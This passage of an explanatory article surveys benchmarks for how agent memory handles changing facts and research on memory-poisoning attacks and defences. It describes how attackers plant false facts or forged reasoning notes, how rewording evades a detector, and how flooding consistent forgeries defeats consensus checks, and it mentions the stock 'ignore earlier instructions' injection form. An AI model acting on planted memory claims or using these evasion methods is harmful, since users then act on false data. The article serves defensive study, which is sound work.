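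The study covers only four lists, all written from the same sentence templates, and tested no memory system with a structured store. A cost limit ruled out models newer than Gemini 2.5. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no question that needed more than the newest-claim rule, but this followed from how they sorted the failures. They counted a question as needing more only if its official answer was missing from the list, and none was missing. Their result still changes what a FactConsolidation score means, because a program can get most of the points by always preferring the latest statement, even though the benchmark's designers now call the ability it tests "selective forgetting".

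### Keeping a fact current is still hard

One reply is that applying even this simple rule takes skill, and that current agents often fail at it. Gemini missed 98 questions that the resolver solved. For 496 questions, the keyword-search agent retrieved every statement the resolver had used, but it answered only 262 of those questions correctly.

Patel tested the skill on LongMemEval's 78 update questions. In one condition, the model had all the relevant sessions in its context window. In the other, it read one session at a time and kept notes of at most 300 characters, which it rewrote after each session. It couldn't reread earlier sessions and had to answer from the notes. The accuracy of gpt-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, was 92% with the full context and 77% with the notes. It answered 13 questions correctly only with the full context and one only with the notes. Two older models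 fell further, from 82% to 63% and from 91% to 64%.

Three hundred characters is only a few sentences, so the notes may have been too short. Patel checked this on 25 questions with one of the older models, gpt-4.1-mini. When the history grew from about two sessions to 48, accuracy fell from 68% to 28%. Raising the limit to about 7,150 characters left accuracy at 28%, because the model got four more questions right but missed four it had previously answered correctly. Patel concludes that conversation length matters more than note length, though 25 questions are too few to rule out a modest benefit from longer notes.

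Some of the lost points come from forgetting a fact entirely rather than failing to replace its old value. When asked where Rachel had moved, gpt-5.4 replied that it had no information about her, so her move had dropped out of the notes. All 78 questions concern facts that changed, so the comparison can't measure how much worse the model is at updating facts than at remembering them.

In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash all the evidence for 306 LongMemEval questions, so missing information could not explain its errors. It got 36 wrong, and two judge models agreed that in 16 of these it had relied on an outdated or incomplete version of the facts. Human annotators assigned fewer failures to this category, so 16 may be too high. Still, some stale answers occur even when the model has the newer fact, and a benchmark that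 detects them measures something useful.

### A reward that ignores the speaker

Patel also turned the update test into a training environment. A model reads a history, answers a question about a fact that changed, and receives the reward

$$r = r_{\text{cur}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{stale}} .$$

Here $r_{\text{cur}}$ is 1 if the answer gives the current value and 0 otherwise, $r_{\text{stale}}$ is −1 if the answer gives a superseded value and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The training run that Patel reports used only the first term.

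The reward depends only on the model's answer and on which values the environment has marked as current and superseded, not on who made the newer claim. Suppose a history contains the PostgreSQL entry and then the sentence about MongoDB, and the environment marks MongoDB as current because it came later. The answer "MongoDB" earns 1, and "PostgreSQL" earns $-\lambda$, or 0 without the penalty. These rewards are the same whether the sentence came from the maintainer or from an attacker's page.

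The formula could also reward a model for resisting a change. If a designer added histories in which an unauthorised source supplies the newer value, and marked the older value as current, the model would earn the reward by keeping PostgreSQL. But in Patel's data, the newer value is always correct. The training histories are 2,000 synthetic timelines of six to eight sessions. Each timeline introduces a fact, later replaces it, and surrounds the replacement with irrelevant sessions.

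Patel trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on these timelines. Its average reward rose from 0.66 to 0.97, and its score on the 78 LongMemEval questions, which it had not seen in training, rose from 7 correct answers (9.0%) to 13 (16.7%). Patel argues that this gain is real because it appeared only once the model had nearly mastered the training timelines and then grew from one checkpoint to the next. However, the result comes from a single training run, and a second could produce a different number.

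Neither the timelines nor the LongMemEval questions would have shown whether the training also made the model quicker to accept planted claims, because accepting the newest claim more readily can only improve a model's score on either test.

With the whole history in context, leading models correctly answered every question about explicit changes in the timelines, because they only had to find the last mention of the fact. Two other benchmarks include questions for which the last mention gives the wrong answer.

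### When the latest mention is out of date

Fan and colleagues built StateMemBench, a set of 234 scenarios about research projects, shopping and personal finance. It has 322 graded questions because the longer scenarios each combine three storylines and ask about all three. Each scenario starts as a small program of events, such as setting a rule, changing a value, granting an exception or withdrawing a statement. A second program replays the events to compute the correct answer, and a language model then turns the events into dialogue.

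Fan and colleagues also wrote several "lazy readers", simple programs that answer by shortcut. One uses the most recent mention of a fact, another uses the most frequent value, and another repeats a stated result without recalculating it. They count a scenario as a trap if at least one lazy reader's answer differs from the full replay's.

The latest mention of a fact can be out of date because facts depend on one another. Suppose a research team plans 1,600 annotations and says it will therefore need five outside annotators. If the team later cuts the plan to 1,200 annotations, the most recently stated number of outside annotators is still five. The agent has to notice that the reason for that number has changed and recalculate it. In other scenarios, a temporary exception lapses, or a value that never replaced the valid one is mentioned more often.

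Systems do poorly on these questions. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Mem0 answered 17.7% correctly, and the model with the full conversation in context answered 14.9%. StateMem, the researchers' own system, reached 36.3%. It records which entries depend on which others and flags the dependents when an entry changes. Fan and colleagues treat its lead as an upper bound because its design resembles the program that generates the answers.

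StateMemBench also includes "anti-traps", where the original value is still correct and only an agent that discards facts too eagerly gets the question wrong. Nearly every system does well on these, but many of the same systems score close to zero on scenarios where values interact or need recalculating. An agent that always keeps old values would produce the same pattern, so a high score on the anti-traps doesn't show that a system can tell when to keep a fact.

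Fan and colleagues call their traps adversarial, meaning that they catch careless readers. The events they list are genuine changes, exceptions and retractions, and none is a lie meant to mislead the agent. They also added instructions to six existing memory and retrieval systems, telling the model to trace each value through the conversation and then resolve conflicts using four rules: later statements replace earlier ones, standing rules outrank single cases, the model recalculates derived quantities, and a fact stays valid until something explicitly replaces it or it expires. The instructions raised accuracy by 32 to 67 percentage points on a sample of 60 questions. All four rules apply the same way whoever is speaking.

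*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests changes that users imply but don't state. It has 400 scenarios, each with three questions, set in chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half the scenarios, a new remark concerns the same fact as an old one but doesn't mention the old value. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later talks about setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, the new remark concerns a different fact, as when a user who cycles to work every day later says that they broke a leg playing basketball. A rule that keeps the latest value for each fact would miss this change, because the user's latest statement about their commute is still that they cycle.

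For the cycling case, the first question asks directly whether the user still commutes by bike. The second assumes the old fact by asking for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third asks for a commuting plan without mentioning the bike or the injury. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the existing models and memory systems that Chao and colleagues tested, at 55.2% overall, while GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. When the new remark concerned the same fact, Gemini answered 92% of the direct questions correctly but only 30% of those that assumed the old value.

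In a question of that second type, the latest claim in the conversation is false. Chao and colleagues call this adversarial probing, although the person asking has an outdated belief and no hostile aim. The false claim repeats an old value, so an agent can reject it by trusting the newer evidence in the history. Trusting newer evidence would lead the agent to accept a planted update, such as an attacker's claim that the project has moved to MongoDB, because the planted update is itself the newer evidence.

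LightMem scored 17.8% on the benchmark, the highest of the existing memory systems in the study. It usually stored the new evidence, and for the first two question types it retrieved that evidence in 77.5% of cases. But it rarely used new evidence to revise old entries. Even when it looked up the relevant old entry as the new evidence arrived, it classified the entry as needing an update only 3.3% of the time.

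Chao and colleagues' system, CUPMEM, makes this decision before any question arrives. When new information comes in, a language model checks the entries it might affect, including entries about other subjects, and decides whether to keep each one, mark it as out of date, replace it or mark its current value as unknown. CUPMEM scored 68.0% using GPT-4o-mini, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o-mini alone.

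Better inference of this kind could also help an attacker. All the evidence in STALE comes from the user's own messages, so a system doesn't need to judge whether a hint is trustworthy. An agent that revises its memory from hints might drop the PostgreSQL entry after reading a page that mentions the team's new MongoDB servers. It could then mark entries about backups and configuration as outdated. A filter that looks only for direct contradictions might miss the first change and those that follow from it.

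### When the newer claim is false

*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a hostile update. It has 12 simulated users, each with about 52 chat sessions over four years and an average of 124 questions. Some questions concern true updates, such as a new job. Others concern preferences that hold under different conditions, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. A third group, called static conflicts, concerns facts that cannot change, such as the user's birthplace. The true birthplace comes up in one session, and a plausible but false one comes up 10 to 45 sessions later. The official answer is still the first, so last-write-wins gets every static conflict wrong.

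The six memory systems that Tao and colleagues tested differed widely on the two kinds of question in which a newer value contradicts an older one:

| Memory system | Correct after a true update | Correct after a false contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LangMem | 49.7% | 19.4% |
| Memobase | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| Letta | 39.6% | 22.2% |
| MemOS | 37.9% | 43.8% |
| A-Mem | 36.0% | 26.4% |
| Mem0 | 12.2% | 19.4% |

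LangMem was best at adopting true updates but tied for last at keeping true facts. Mem0 came last on both, so its failure to adopt new values didn't protect it from false ones. Memobase came second on both, which suggests that a system can be good at one without giving up the other. Six systems are too few to establish a general pattern.

In the last column, a wrong answer can mean that the system accepted the false claim or that it couldn't find the fact at all. Even MemOS placed the entry with the true value among its top three search results in only 57% of static conflicts. A correct answer is also ambiguous. Memobase gave the true value in 41.7% of cases, but when asked whether the history contained a contradiction, it identified one only 6.9% of the time, so it may have kept the true value without ever comparing it with the false one.

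Tao and colleagues describe no attacker and don't label the false mention with a source. A system could pass the test by keeping the first value of facts that can't change, such as a birthplace, and the latest value of facts that can, such as a job. That rule would reject a planted birthplace, but it would also reject a user's correction of a birthplace the assistant had recorded wrongly. The benchmark has no questions about such corrections, because the first value is always true. The rule also wouldn't help with the MongoDB claim, because a project can change its database. Tao and colleagues recommend that memory systems store each fact's source, dates and conditions, but their scoring gives no separate credit for doing so.

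### What a high score shows about planted claims

One version of the coding assistant might adopt every newer claim about the project, while another adopts a newer claim only if it comes from the maintainer. If every update in a benchmark comes from someone entitled to make it, both versions give the same answers and get the same score. LongMemEval's update questions are like this, because users themselves report changes in what they have told the assistant. An assistant could therefore get a perfect score on them whether it believes every web page it opens or can't be misled by any.

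FactConsolidation could even favour the first assistant. Its statements have no named speakers, so a memory system that requires a trusted source before it replaces anything might keep the first value for every fact. The first-value version of the resolver, which does this, scored about 15%. An assistant could reasonably treat the prompt's rule as the user's permission to believe the newest statement. But the benchmark's official code supplies that rule with the question, after the system has stored the list, so a system that decides what to accept at the write step would have to decide without the rule. Developers who choose designs by score would then have a reason to remove a safeguard that real deployments need.

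A high score on an update benchmark is still some evidence that an agent can adopt an authoritative correction. A secure agent needs this ability, because an assistant that loses new facts or keeps answering from old ones may go on using a planted value after the maintainer has corrected it. None of these benchmarks tests whether the agent would refuse the same sentence from someone else, which would require varying the speaker while keeping the wording fixed.

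## Why the text of a claim does not show whether it is true

If a maintainer and an attacker make the same claim that the project has moved to MongoDB, a memory system that decides using only the new sentence and the stored entries can't tell the two claims apart. Credibility-limited revision has this limit when its credible set contains only sentences. Rules that involve chance or a language model's judgement have it too, because the input is the same in both cases, however good the model is.

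Let $x$ be the new sentence, $M$ the existing memory and $a(x, M)$ the probability that the rule accepts $x$. Take $n$ authoritative corrections, and for each one an attack with the same wording against the same memory. The correction acceptance rate is the share of authoritative corrections that the system adopts, and for these pairs its expected value is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(x_i, M_i),$$

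which is also the expected share of the attacks that it adopts. A rule that adopts 95% of the corrections will adopt about 95% of the matching attacks. A stricter threshold lowers both rates equally.

Real attacks don't always match real corrections. Let $P$ be the distribution of sentences and memories among corrections, and $Q$ the distribution among attacks. Then

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_P[a] - \mathbb{E}_Q[a]\,\big| \;\leq\; d(P, Q),$$

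where $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same set of cases. It is 0 if corrections and attacks look alike, and 1 if no case could come from both. A clumsy attacker leaves a large distance, and a text-based detector may then work well. But the attacker chooses the wording, and can shrink the distance by writing as a maintainer would.

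When a claim's wording is equally likely to come from a legitimate source or an attacker, reading it doesn't change the odds that the claim was planted. If 2% of such claims are planted, the chance that this one is planted is still 2% after the system has read it. The system can't tell from the text which claims are planted, so it can only accept them all or refuse them all, depending on which mistake does more harm.

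Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks*, describe the same problem in terms of what to store. An agent has to store new input to follow a real change but must not store it if it is an attack, so no fixed write rule handles both. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, give an example from office email. An attacker sends a message saying that a colleague's email address has changed, the agent stores the new address, and the user's next email to that colleague goes to the attacker. A colleague who had changed address would send much the same message.

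Checking entries at retrieval instead of at the write step doesn't solve this. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that retrieval filters rely on poison being visible in an entry's content. An agent's summary of a poisoned source can look just like a summary of an honest one.

### Contradiction and automatic deletion

A genuine correction conflicts with what is stored, since otherwise there would be nothing to correct. A memory system that treats such conflicts as a warning sign would therefore flag genuine corrections too.

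Comparing the claim with more of the memory doesn't help either. The assistant may have a dozen entries about PostgreSQL backups, drivers and settings that all conflict with the MongoDB claim, but a real migration would make those entries out of date too. A true change that affects many entries will therefore look more inconsistent at first than one that affects few.

Other systems delete the older entry when a new one contradicts it, which an attacker can also exploit. *ER-MIA* (Piehl, Xi and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about Mem0's DELETE operation. The attacker in that study has no access to the store, but can plant a contradiction that causes the system's own update step to delete a true entry. If the assistant deletes "PostgreSQL" and the maintainer later finds and removes the false "MongoDB", the memory no longer records which database the project uses.

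Piehl and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this concern but don't isolate it. They planted contradictions of stored facts in Mem0 and in A-Mem, which links notes and doesn't delete them. With Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, the contradictions lowered Mem0's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the official answers, by 50.1% and A-Mem's by only 10.1%. They list Mem0's update step as one likely reason, but another is its flat store, where planted entries compete directly with true ones. Much of the damage may also have come from clutter in the search results, because planting stored sentences with their words shuffled lowered Mem0's score by 38.4%.

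Piehl and colleagues suggest marking entries as disputed instead of deleting them, or keeping both versions with a conflict flag, much as MoM's CONTEST operation does. This preserves the true value and lets the assistant tell the user about the conflict. But anyone who can get text into the memory can put any fact in dispute, and the maintainer's real correction would also be delayed, as with CONTEST.

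### Plain false statements against a screening pipeline

Karunanidhi tested what happens when an attacker simply states something false to a memory system that screens incoming text for signs of an attack. For each of 120 questions from LongMemEval, he gave a language model the question and its true answer, and the model invented a plausible false answer and wrote three short chat exchanges asserting it. For example, one user has 20 Spotify playlists, and in a planted exchange the assistant says there are 15. The model wrote the exchanges in a single pass, without testing variants on the memory system. The 360 exchanges made up about 1.2% of the stored material.

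Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300. The planted exchanges reused key words from the questions, so they matched the questions better than the genuine evidence did, and one of them ranked first in the search results every time. The system retrieved 15 entries per question, of which three on average were planted. The answering model sometimes repeated the false value, but this accounts for only part of the drop in accuracy.

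A pipeline screened every exchange before storage. It checks length and format, looks for passwords and personal data, applies rules for typical injection phrases, and finally classifies the text with a language model. In a separate test, it caught 83.2% of 250 hidden instructions (indirect prompt injections). It refused none of the 360 false exchanges, but it did refuse 109 of 124,462 genuine exchanges from the full benchmark because they contained strings that looked like passwords.

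The pipeline could refuse the playlist exchange as false only if it knew how many playlists the user has, and an agent with that knowledge wouldn't need the memory. Karunanidhi therefore argues that a better content-only detector would not change the result, because telling a false statement from a true one generally requires evidence from outside the text. A stricter screen that refused the statement that the user has 15 playlists would be harmful because it would also refuse a true report from a user who had deleted five.

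Karunanidhi works for Quantify Labs, which makes Aegis, the memory system he tested. He therefore has an interest in the outcome, although these results are unfavourable to the product. He used one memory system, one answering model and a sample of 120 questions. His attacker didn't adapt to the defences, so a more persistent one could probably do more damage.

ER-MIA provides some independent support. For each question, Piehl and colleagues planted one fabricated answer in Mem0 and A-Mem, and F1 fell by at least 40% with each of three models. With one or two planted entries per question, these entries made up roughly 10% of the memory, a much larger share than in Karunanidhi's test.

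### False facts and hidden instructions

Screening works better against hidden instructions because they have a form that detectors can learn. A typical one tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and do something else. Ordinary conversation rarely contains such sentences. Karunanidhi also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge on its own. It caught 93.2% of the indirect injections and flagged only 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained words typical of attacks.

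The pipeline's recall of 0.832 is weaker evidence that detectors recognise instructions. The stage that looks for passwords and personal data caught 155 of the 250 injections because they contained strings that resembled credentials, and the injection rules caught no others. The language model then raised recall from 0.620 to 0.832. Karunanidhi's summary reports the 0.832 alongside a false-alarm rate of 1.5% on the harmless sentences, but that rate covers only the stages before the language model. The full pipeline's rate was 3.5%.

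Filtering out instructions is still worthwhile because instructions can do more damage than false facts. In ER-MIA, planted orders to deny all knowledge of a topic lowered Mem0's F1 by 71.5%, compared with 50.1% for contradictions. But a filter that catches only instructions gives attackers a reason to switch to plain statements.

Some planted entries fall between the two. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a stored instruction to always prioritise urgent-looking emails. It looks like sensible office advice and does harm only when a phishing email arrives. The paper cites a benchmark in which detectors based on language models missed 66% of poisoned memory entries.

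A statement of fact can act as an instruction. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) studies an attack called FARMA, which plants false notes in the agent's record of its own reasoning, such as a note that it has finished validating a source. The agent then skips the validation without being told to. SENTINEL, a defence designed for this attack, looks for signals in the text of such notes. When a language model was given the list of signals and reworded the notes to avoid them, the attack succeeded as often as with no defence.

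### Implausible claims and outside records

The text of a claim gives some evidence about whether it is true. A filter could reject a claim that the user was born in 1850, or that the project runs on a database that has never existed. This would stop attacks that depend on an absurd claim, but most attackers can use a plausible one instead. Projects do move from PostgreSQL to MongoDB, and 15 is as plausible a number of playlists as 20. A stricter filter would also reject more true updates, because real changes can be surprising.

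Another remedy is to check the fact against an outside source. The assistant could connect to the project's servers and see which database they run. This can work even when the maintainer's claim and the attacker's claim are worded identically, because the decision no longer depends only on the claim and the memory. If only one of the claims follows a real migration, the assistant will find a different database in each case.

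*Proof-of-Execution Memory* applies this to claims about the agent's own past actions. Its defence checks an execution record to see what happened, so a note saying that a validation is complete isn't enough to make the agent skip it. The reported attack success rate fell to 0%, with no false alarms in any of nine combinations of model and scenario. Rewording the note doesn't help an attacker, because the defence doesn't depend on its wording.

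A lookup requires a record that the assistant can reach and the attacker can't change. If the assistant checks the MongoDB claim with a web search, it may find the attacker's page again. The record must also be about the same thing as the claim. If the team has decided to migrate next month, the servers will still be running PostgreSQL, and an assistant that checks them might wrongly reject the maintainer's announcement of the decision.

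Even a memory that contains only true records can mislead an agent. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) formed memories from authentic, successful experiences and changed only which ones the system kept or the order in which it consolidated them. Either change could lead the agent to make choices it had not made with the original memory. Verifying each record separately would not have revealed a problem.

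### Agreement among memories

A-MemGuard checks memories against one another instead of against an outside record. Wei and colleagues start from the idea that a poisoned memory may look harmless by itself but lead the agent to reason differently from the way its other memories would. For each request, the system retrieves several related memories, four in the main experiments. It then proceeds as follows:

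1. The model reasons about the request separately with each memory, and the system reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of entities and relations.
2. A scoring function measures how far each chain departs from the others. The system drops any memory whose chain exceeds a threshold.
3. The system stores the rejected chain in a separate memory of "lessons". Before the agent acts, the system compares the agent's plan with these lessons, and the agent revises the plan if it resembles one of them.

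Wei and colleagues tested this against AgentPoison on an agent that answers questions about electronic health records. With GPT-4o-mini and one of two retrieval methods, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 2.13% at the retrieval stage and from 100% to 36.17% at the end of the task. The paper's headline claim of a reduction of over 95% therefore holds only for the retrieval stage in this configuration. In other configurations, the final rate for this agent was as low as 6.38%.

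The defense in *A-MemGuard* reduced the average success rate of MINJA, the attack that uses only ordinary queries, from 66.7% to 25.6% with GPT-4o-mini. In the same configuration, accuracy on harmless health-record tasks fell from 83.0% to 71.3%, while accuracy on a set of general-knowledge questions rose from 63.0% to 76.7%. The paper has since appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

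The method relies on most retrieved memories being benign, an assumption Wei and colleagues state. Retrieving more memories makes a few poisoned ones easier to outvote. With a Llama model, retrieving eight memories instead of four reduced final attack success from 36.17% to 4.25%. But an attacker can also plant more entries. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) says that A-MemGuard works when attackers plant few entries but fails against FARMA, which floods the store with consistent forgeries until they become the consensus. In Karunanidhi's test, three planted exchanges supported each false answer. If a system retrieved those three and one true entry, the true entry would be the outlier. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das argue that such coordinated attacks are visible in metadata, which content-only defences ignore.

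Agreement is also a poor guide to facts that change. Torres and colleagues think A-MemGuard doesn't apply to memories that store facts, because these don't produce comparable lines of reasoning. An agent with many past examples of handling health records can compare the approaches they suggest, but it may have only one entry about the project's database, and then the method has nothing to compare that entry with.

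With several entries, the vote can go against the maintainer. If ten old entries mention PostgreSQL when the maintainer's correction to MongoDB arrives, the correction is the outlier. A-MemGuard could drop it and store the reasoning based on it as a lesson, which would make the assistant reconsider later plans that use MongoDB. Unlike last-write-wins, which favours the attacker's newest claim, a vote among old memories favours the old value even after the facts have changed. Wei and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary tasks but didn't report a separate result for facts that had changed.

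Zhao and colleagues retested A-MemGuard with Qwen3-4B, a small model, managing the memory. They counted an answer only if it was correct and the entries given to the answering model included all the evidence it needed, up to date and free of attacks. Compared with the same model using a plain memory prompt, A-MemGuard raised the score on poisoned cases from 5.0% to 21.3%, but lowered it on ordinary questions from 40.6% to 33.3%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the loss to A-MemGuard dropping valid records that looked inconsistent. On questions about changed facts, none of the existing systems they tested scored above 11.2%.

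On a separate set of AgentPoison attacks, A-MemGuard did worse than the plain prompt, scoring 44.0% against 64.0%. The share of attacks that got a poisoned entry through to the answering model was 42.0% with A-MemGuard and 0% with the plain prompt. This may be partly because A-MemGuard stored every input and filtered only at retrieval, whereas the plain version could reject an input before storing it. These results suggest that the protection depends heavily on the model and on how the system stores its memories. They don't directly contradict the original results, because the model and setup were different and the 21.3% comes from only 47 attacked questions.

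What each remedy can catch depends on the kind of fact:

| Planted claim | Plausibility filter | Outside lookup | Agreement among memories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The capital of India is Grosseto | Likely to catch it | A reference work settles it | Can catch it if other entries name New Delhi |
| The user has 15 playlists | Misses it | Works if the agent can open the account | Fails if planted entries outnumber true ones |
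| The project has moved to MongoDB | Misses it | Works if the agent can inspect the servers | May reject it, but may also reject a real migration |
| The agent has already validated the source | Misses it | The execution record settles it | Works until forged entries form the majority |
| The maintainer now prefers MongoDB for new projects | Misses it | No independent record may exist | May reject it, but may also reject a real change of mind |

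The assistant can check the last claim by asking the maintainer, but the maintainer then has to answer a question each time a web page or document mentions their preferences. Otherwise, the assistant has to determine whether the claim came from the maintainer.

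## Weighing a claim by its source

A memory system that records where each claim came from can give the maintainer's message about MongoDB more weight than the same sentence on a web page. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) tests when such weights help and when they fail, using a memory system called Nous. For each fact, Nous stores a probability for every value it has received. The coding assistant's entry for the database might be 95% PostgreSQL and 5% MongoDB, and the assistant would answer with PostgreSQL, the more probable value.

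Each new report shifts these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Suppose a report names the value $o$, the entry has $n$ possible values, and $r$ is the report's reliability, meaning the probability that it names the true value. The probability $p(v)$ of each value then becomes

$$p'(v) = \frac{L(v)\,p(v)}{\sum_{u} L(u)\,p(u)}, \qquad L(v) = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } v = o, \\[2pt] \dfrac{1-r}{n-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

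Here $L(v)$ is the probability of seeing this report if $v$ were the true value.

Singh ran Nous on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations between two people. The system had no information about reliability, so every report got the same $r$. On three of the conversations, with 385 questions, last-write-wins did about as well as the Bayesian update. Last-write-wins scored 72.46 and the update 69.62 when a language model graded the answers, and they scored 36.27 and 36.77, respectively, on word overlap with the official answers. This is probably because LoCoMo rarely contains contradictory reports from sources of different quality.

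A simulation of the update alone, without a language model, fits this explanation. When all reports had the same reliability, the update scored 67.1 and last-write-wins 73.5. When each report came with its source's true reliability, the update scored 100 and last-write-wins 74.3.

### Reliability inferred from wording

Real conversations don't come with reliability scores, so Singh had a language model estimate them from each speaker's wording. Words such as "maybe" and "I think" lowered the score, while "confirmed" and "definitely" raised it. The test had 60 invented scenarios in five groups. In each scenario, several statements described a changing fact, some of them false, and the system had to give the current value.

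| Situation | Last-write-wins | Most frequent value | Model that reads every statement | Nous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable value with noise | 42 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| Conflict between reports of unequal reliability | 25 | 0 | 83 | 100 |
| Clean change | 100 | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Recent change | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Confidence inverted | 42 | 50 | 17 | 0 |

Over the first four groups, Nous averaged 100, last-write-wins 67, and a model that read all the statements in order 90. In the last group, speakers hedged the true value and stated a false one with confidence, and Nous got every scenario wrong. Singh included this group as a check, expecting the method to fail. In the other four, confident statements were true by design, so the perfect score shows that the update can use confidence when it is a good signal, but not that people's confidence is a good signal in practice.

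An attacker can produce the inverted case at will. Singh wrote false claims that a project's database was now MongoDB, describing them as confirmed and verified. The model gave these claims an average reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged wording. Singh wrote both the claims and the scoring rubric, so the result shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is in deployed systems.

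### A ceiling set by the channel

Singh's remedy is to limit a report's reliability by the rating of the channel it arrived on:

$$r = \min(r_{\text{provenance}},\; r_{\text{content}}).$$

Confident wording can't raise a claim's score above its channel's rating, though hedged wording can still lower it. If web pages are rated 0.2, a claim that a page calls confirmed and verified still scores 0.2.

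To test the cap, Singh simulated a memory that had received four trusted reports of the true value. An attacker then added between 1 and 50 false reports through a channel with a rating of 0.2. The table gives the attack success rate over 400 trials for each combination:

| Memory strategy | 1 false write | 3 | 10 | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last-write-wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
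| Keep everything, take the majority | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Bayesian, reliability from wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bayesian, capped by channel | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Singh gave the false reports the same rating as the true ones, the attack again succeeded every time, so the protection comes from the source rating and not from Bayes' rule. The cap held for channels rated up to 0.5, regardless of the number of writes, but failed for channels rated above about 0.55.

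### Why the threshold lies near one half

A constructed example with two possible values, PostgreSQL and MongoDB, explains that threshold. With only two values, each report multiplies the odds of the value it names by $r/(1-r)$. If the two start out equally likely and the maintainer mentions PostgreSQL four times with a reliability of 0.9, the odds for PostgreSQL are

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^4 = 9^4 = 6{,}561 \text{ to } 1.$$

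Now suppose that reports of MongoDB have a reliability of 0.6. Each multiplies the odds of MongoDB by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. After 21 reports, PostgreSQL is still slightly more probable, but 22 reports multiply the odds by about 7,482, which makes MongoDB more probable. If the reports have a reliability of 0.2, each multiplies the odds of MongoDB by 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so each counts against MongoDB and no number of them can overturn the belief.

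False reports with any reliability above 0.5 will therefore succeed if repeated enough, and a higher reliability only reduces the number needed. In this example, 50 false reports succeed if their reliability is at least about 0.544. This is close to the value of about 0.55 above which Singh's defence failed, and more reports would bring the threshold closer to 0.5.

The same arithmetic gives reason to doubt the table's row showing that a single confident false claim succeeds 100% of the time. One false report with a reliability of 0.96 multiplies the odds by 24, which is not enough to overturn four genuine reports at 0.9. It could overturn them only if their reliability averaged below about 0.69. The 100% result therefore depends on how the simulation scored the genuine reports.

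The limit of 0.5 also applies only to facts with two possible values. With $n$ values, the formula spreads the remaining probability $1-r$ over the $n-1$ others, and a report counts in favour of its value whenever $r$ exceeds $1/n$. If the entry also lists MySQL, a report of MongoDB at 0.4 raises MongoDB's odds against PostgreSQL by a third. With six databases listed, even a report at 0.2 counts in MongoDB's favour. Nous extends the list whenever a report names a new value, so a channel that looks safe with two values can become unsafe later.

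Repetition has this effect because the formula treats every report as independent. If the assistant counted each website only once, however often the claim appeared there, a reliability of 0.6 would reduce the odds for PostgreSQL only from 6,561 to 4,374. But reports from different websites may not be independent either, because an attacker may control several websites and legitimate websites copy from one another.

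### What a low rating does to a true report

In the Bayesian formula, a rating of 0.2 with two possible values means that the source is wrong four times out of five. Most web pages aren't that unreliable; the system just knows little about them. If such a page correctly said that the project runs on PostgreSQL, the formula would divide the odds of PostgreSQL by four, and seven of these accurate pages would be enough to overturn the maintainer's four statements. A rating of $1/n$ would avoid this by giving a report no weight in either direction, but then a genuine correction from that channel would have no effect.

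Singh tested how the cap affects corrections by sending true corrections through a channel rated 0.3. Average accuracy fell from 100% without the cap to 54% with it. With the cap, accuracy was 21% under heavy noise and 88% when conflicts were sparse. In a small coding assistant built on one software repository, the cap blocked a false claim from the web about a move to MongoDB, but the assistant also gave the wrong answer after a legitimate correction from a low-trust source. Without the cap, the assistant let the false claim through and answered correctly after the correction.

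A maintainer might announce the migration on the project's public blog, which the assistant reads as a web page. If the system gives the whole web channel a single rating, it treats this post like the attacker's page. To tell the two apart, it would need to know that the blog belongs to the project and that the blog's owner has the authority to decide what the project runs on. The rating therefore has to depend on both the source and the fact, as authority does.

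All of these results come from synthetic data, and Singh used an oracle to give the system the correct channel ratings. The cap also fails if the attacker's text reaches the memory through a trusted tool and takes on that tool's rating. Singh estimated the benefit of preventing this but did not build the mechanism.

### Ratings learned from past behaviour

A system can compute a writer's rating from its past writes instead of relying on an oracle. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a memory shared by several agents, in which each agent's trust score rises after consistent writes and falls after contradictory ones. An agent whose score drops below 0.3 can no longer write or delete entries.

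In simulations with 200 operations per agent, well-behaved agents ended with a score of about 0.95, and an agent that planted false entries ended with 0.048. An agent that behaved well for 100 operations before it began planting contradictions ended with 0.249, low enough to be blocked. But its score fell only as the contradictions accumulated, so its early false entries would have been accepted while its score was still high.

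The record also penalises anyone who makes many corrections, because a correction contradicts what the memory holds. In Bhardwaj's published formula, a contradictory write lowers the score by up to 0.02 and a consistent one raises it by up to 0.01. A writer that starts at 1.0 and only corrects old entries would fall below 0.3 after a little over 40 corrections. The formula also rewards recalls that the system has verified, which could offset this if the corrections prove useful. The score belongs to the agent that writes the entry, so if the coding assistant stores both the maintainer's statements and sentences from web pages, one score covers both.

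### Source weights in search ranking

Systems can also apply source ratings when they search the memory. Aegis, the system that Karunanidhi attacked with plain false statements, ranks entries by a weighted sum. Leaving out the terms for age and past usefulness, the score of an entry $m$ for a query $q$ is

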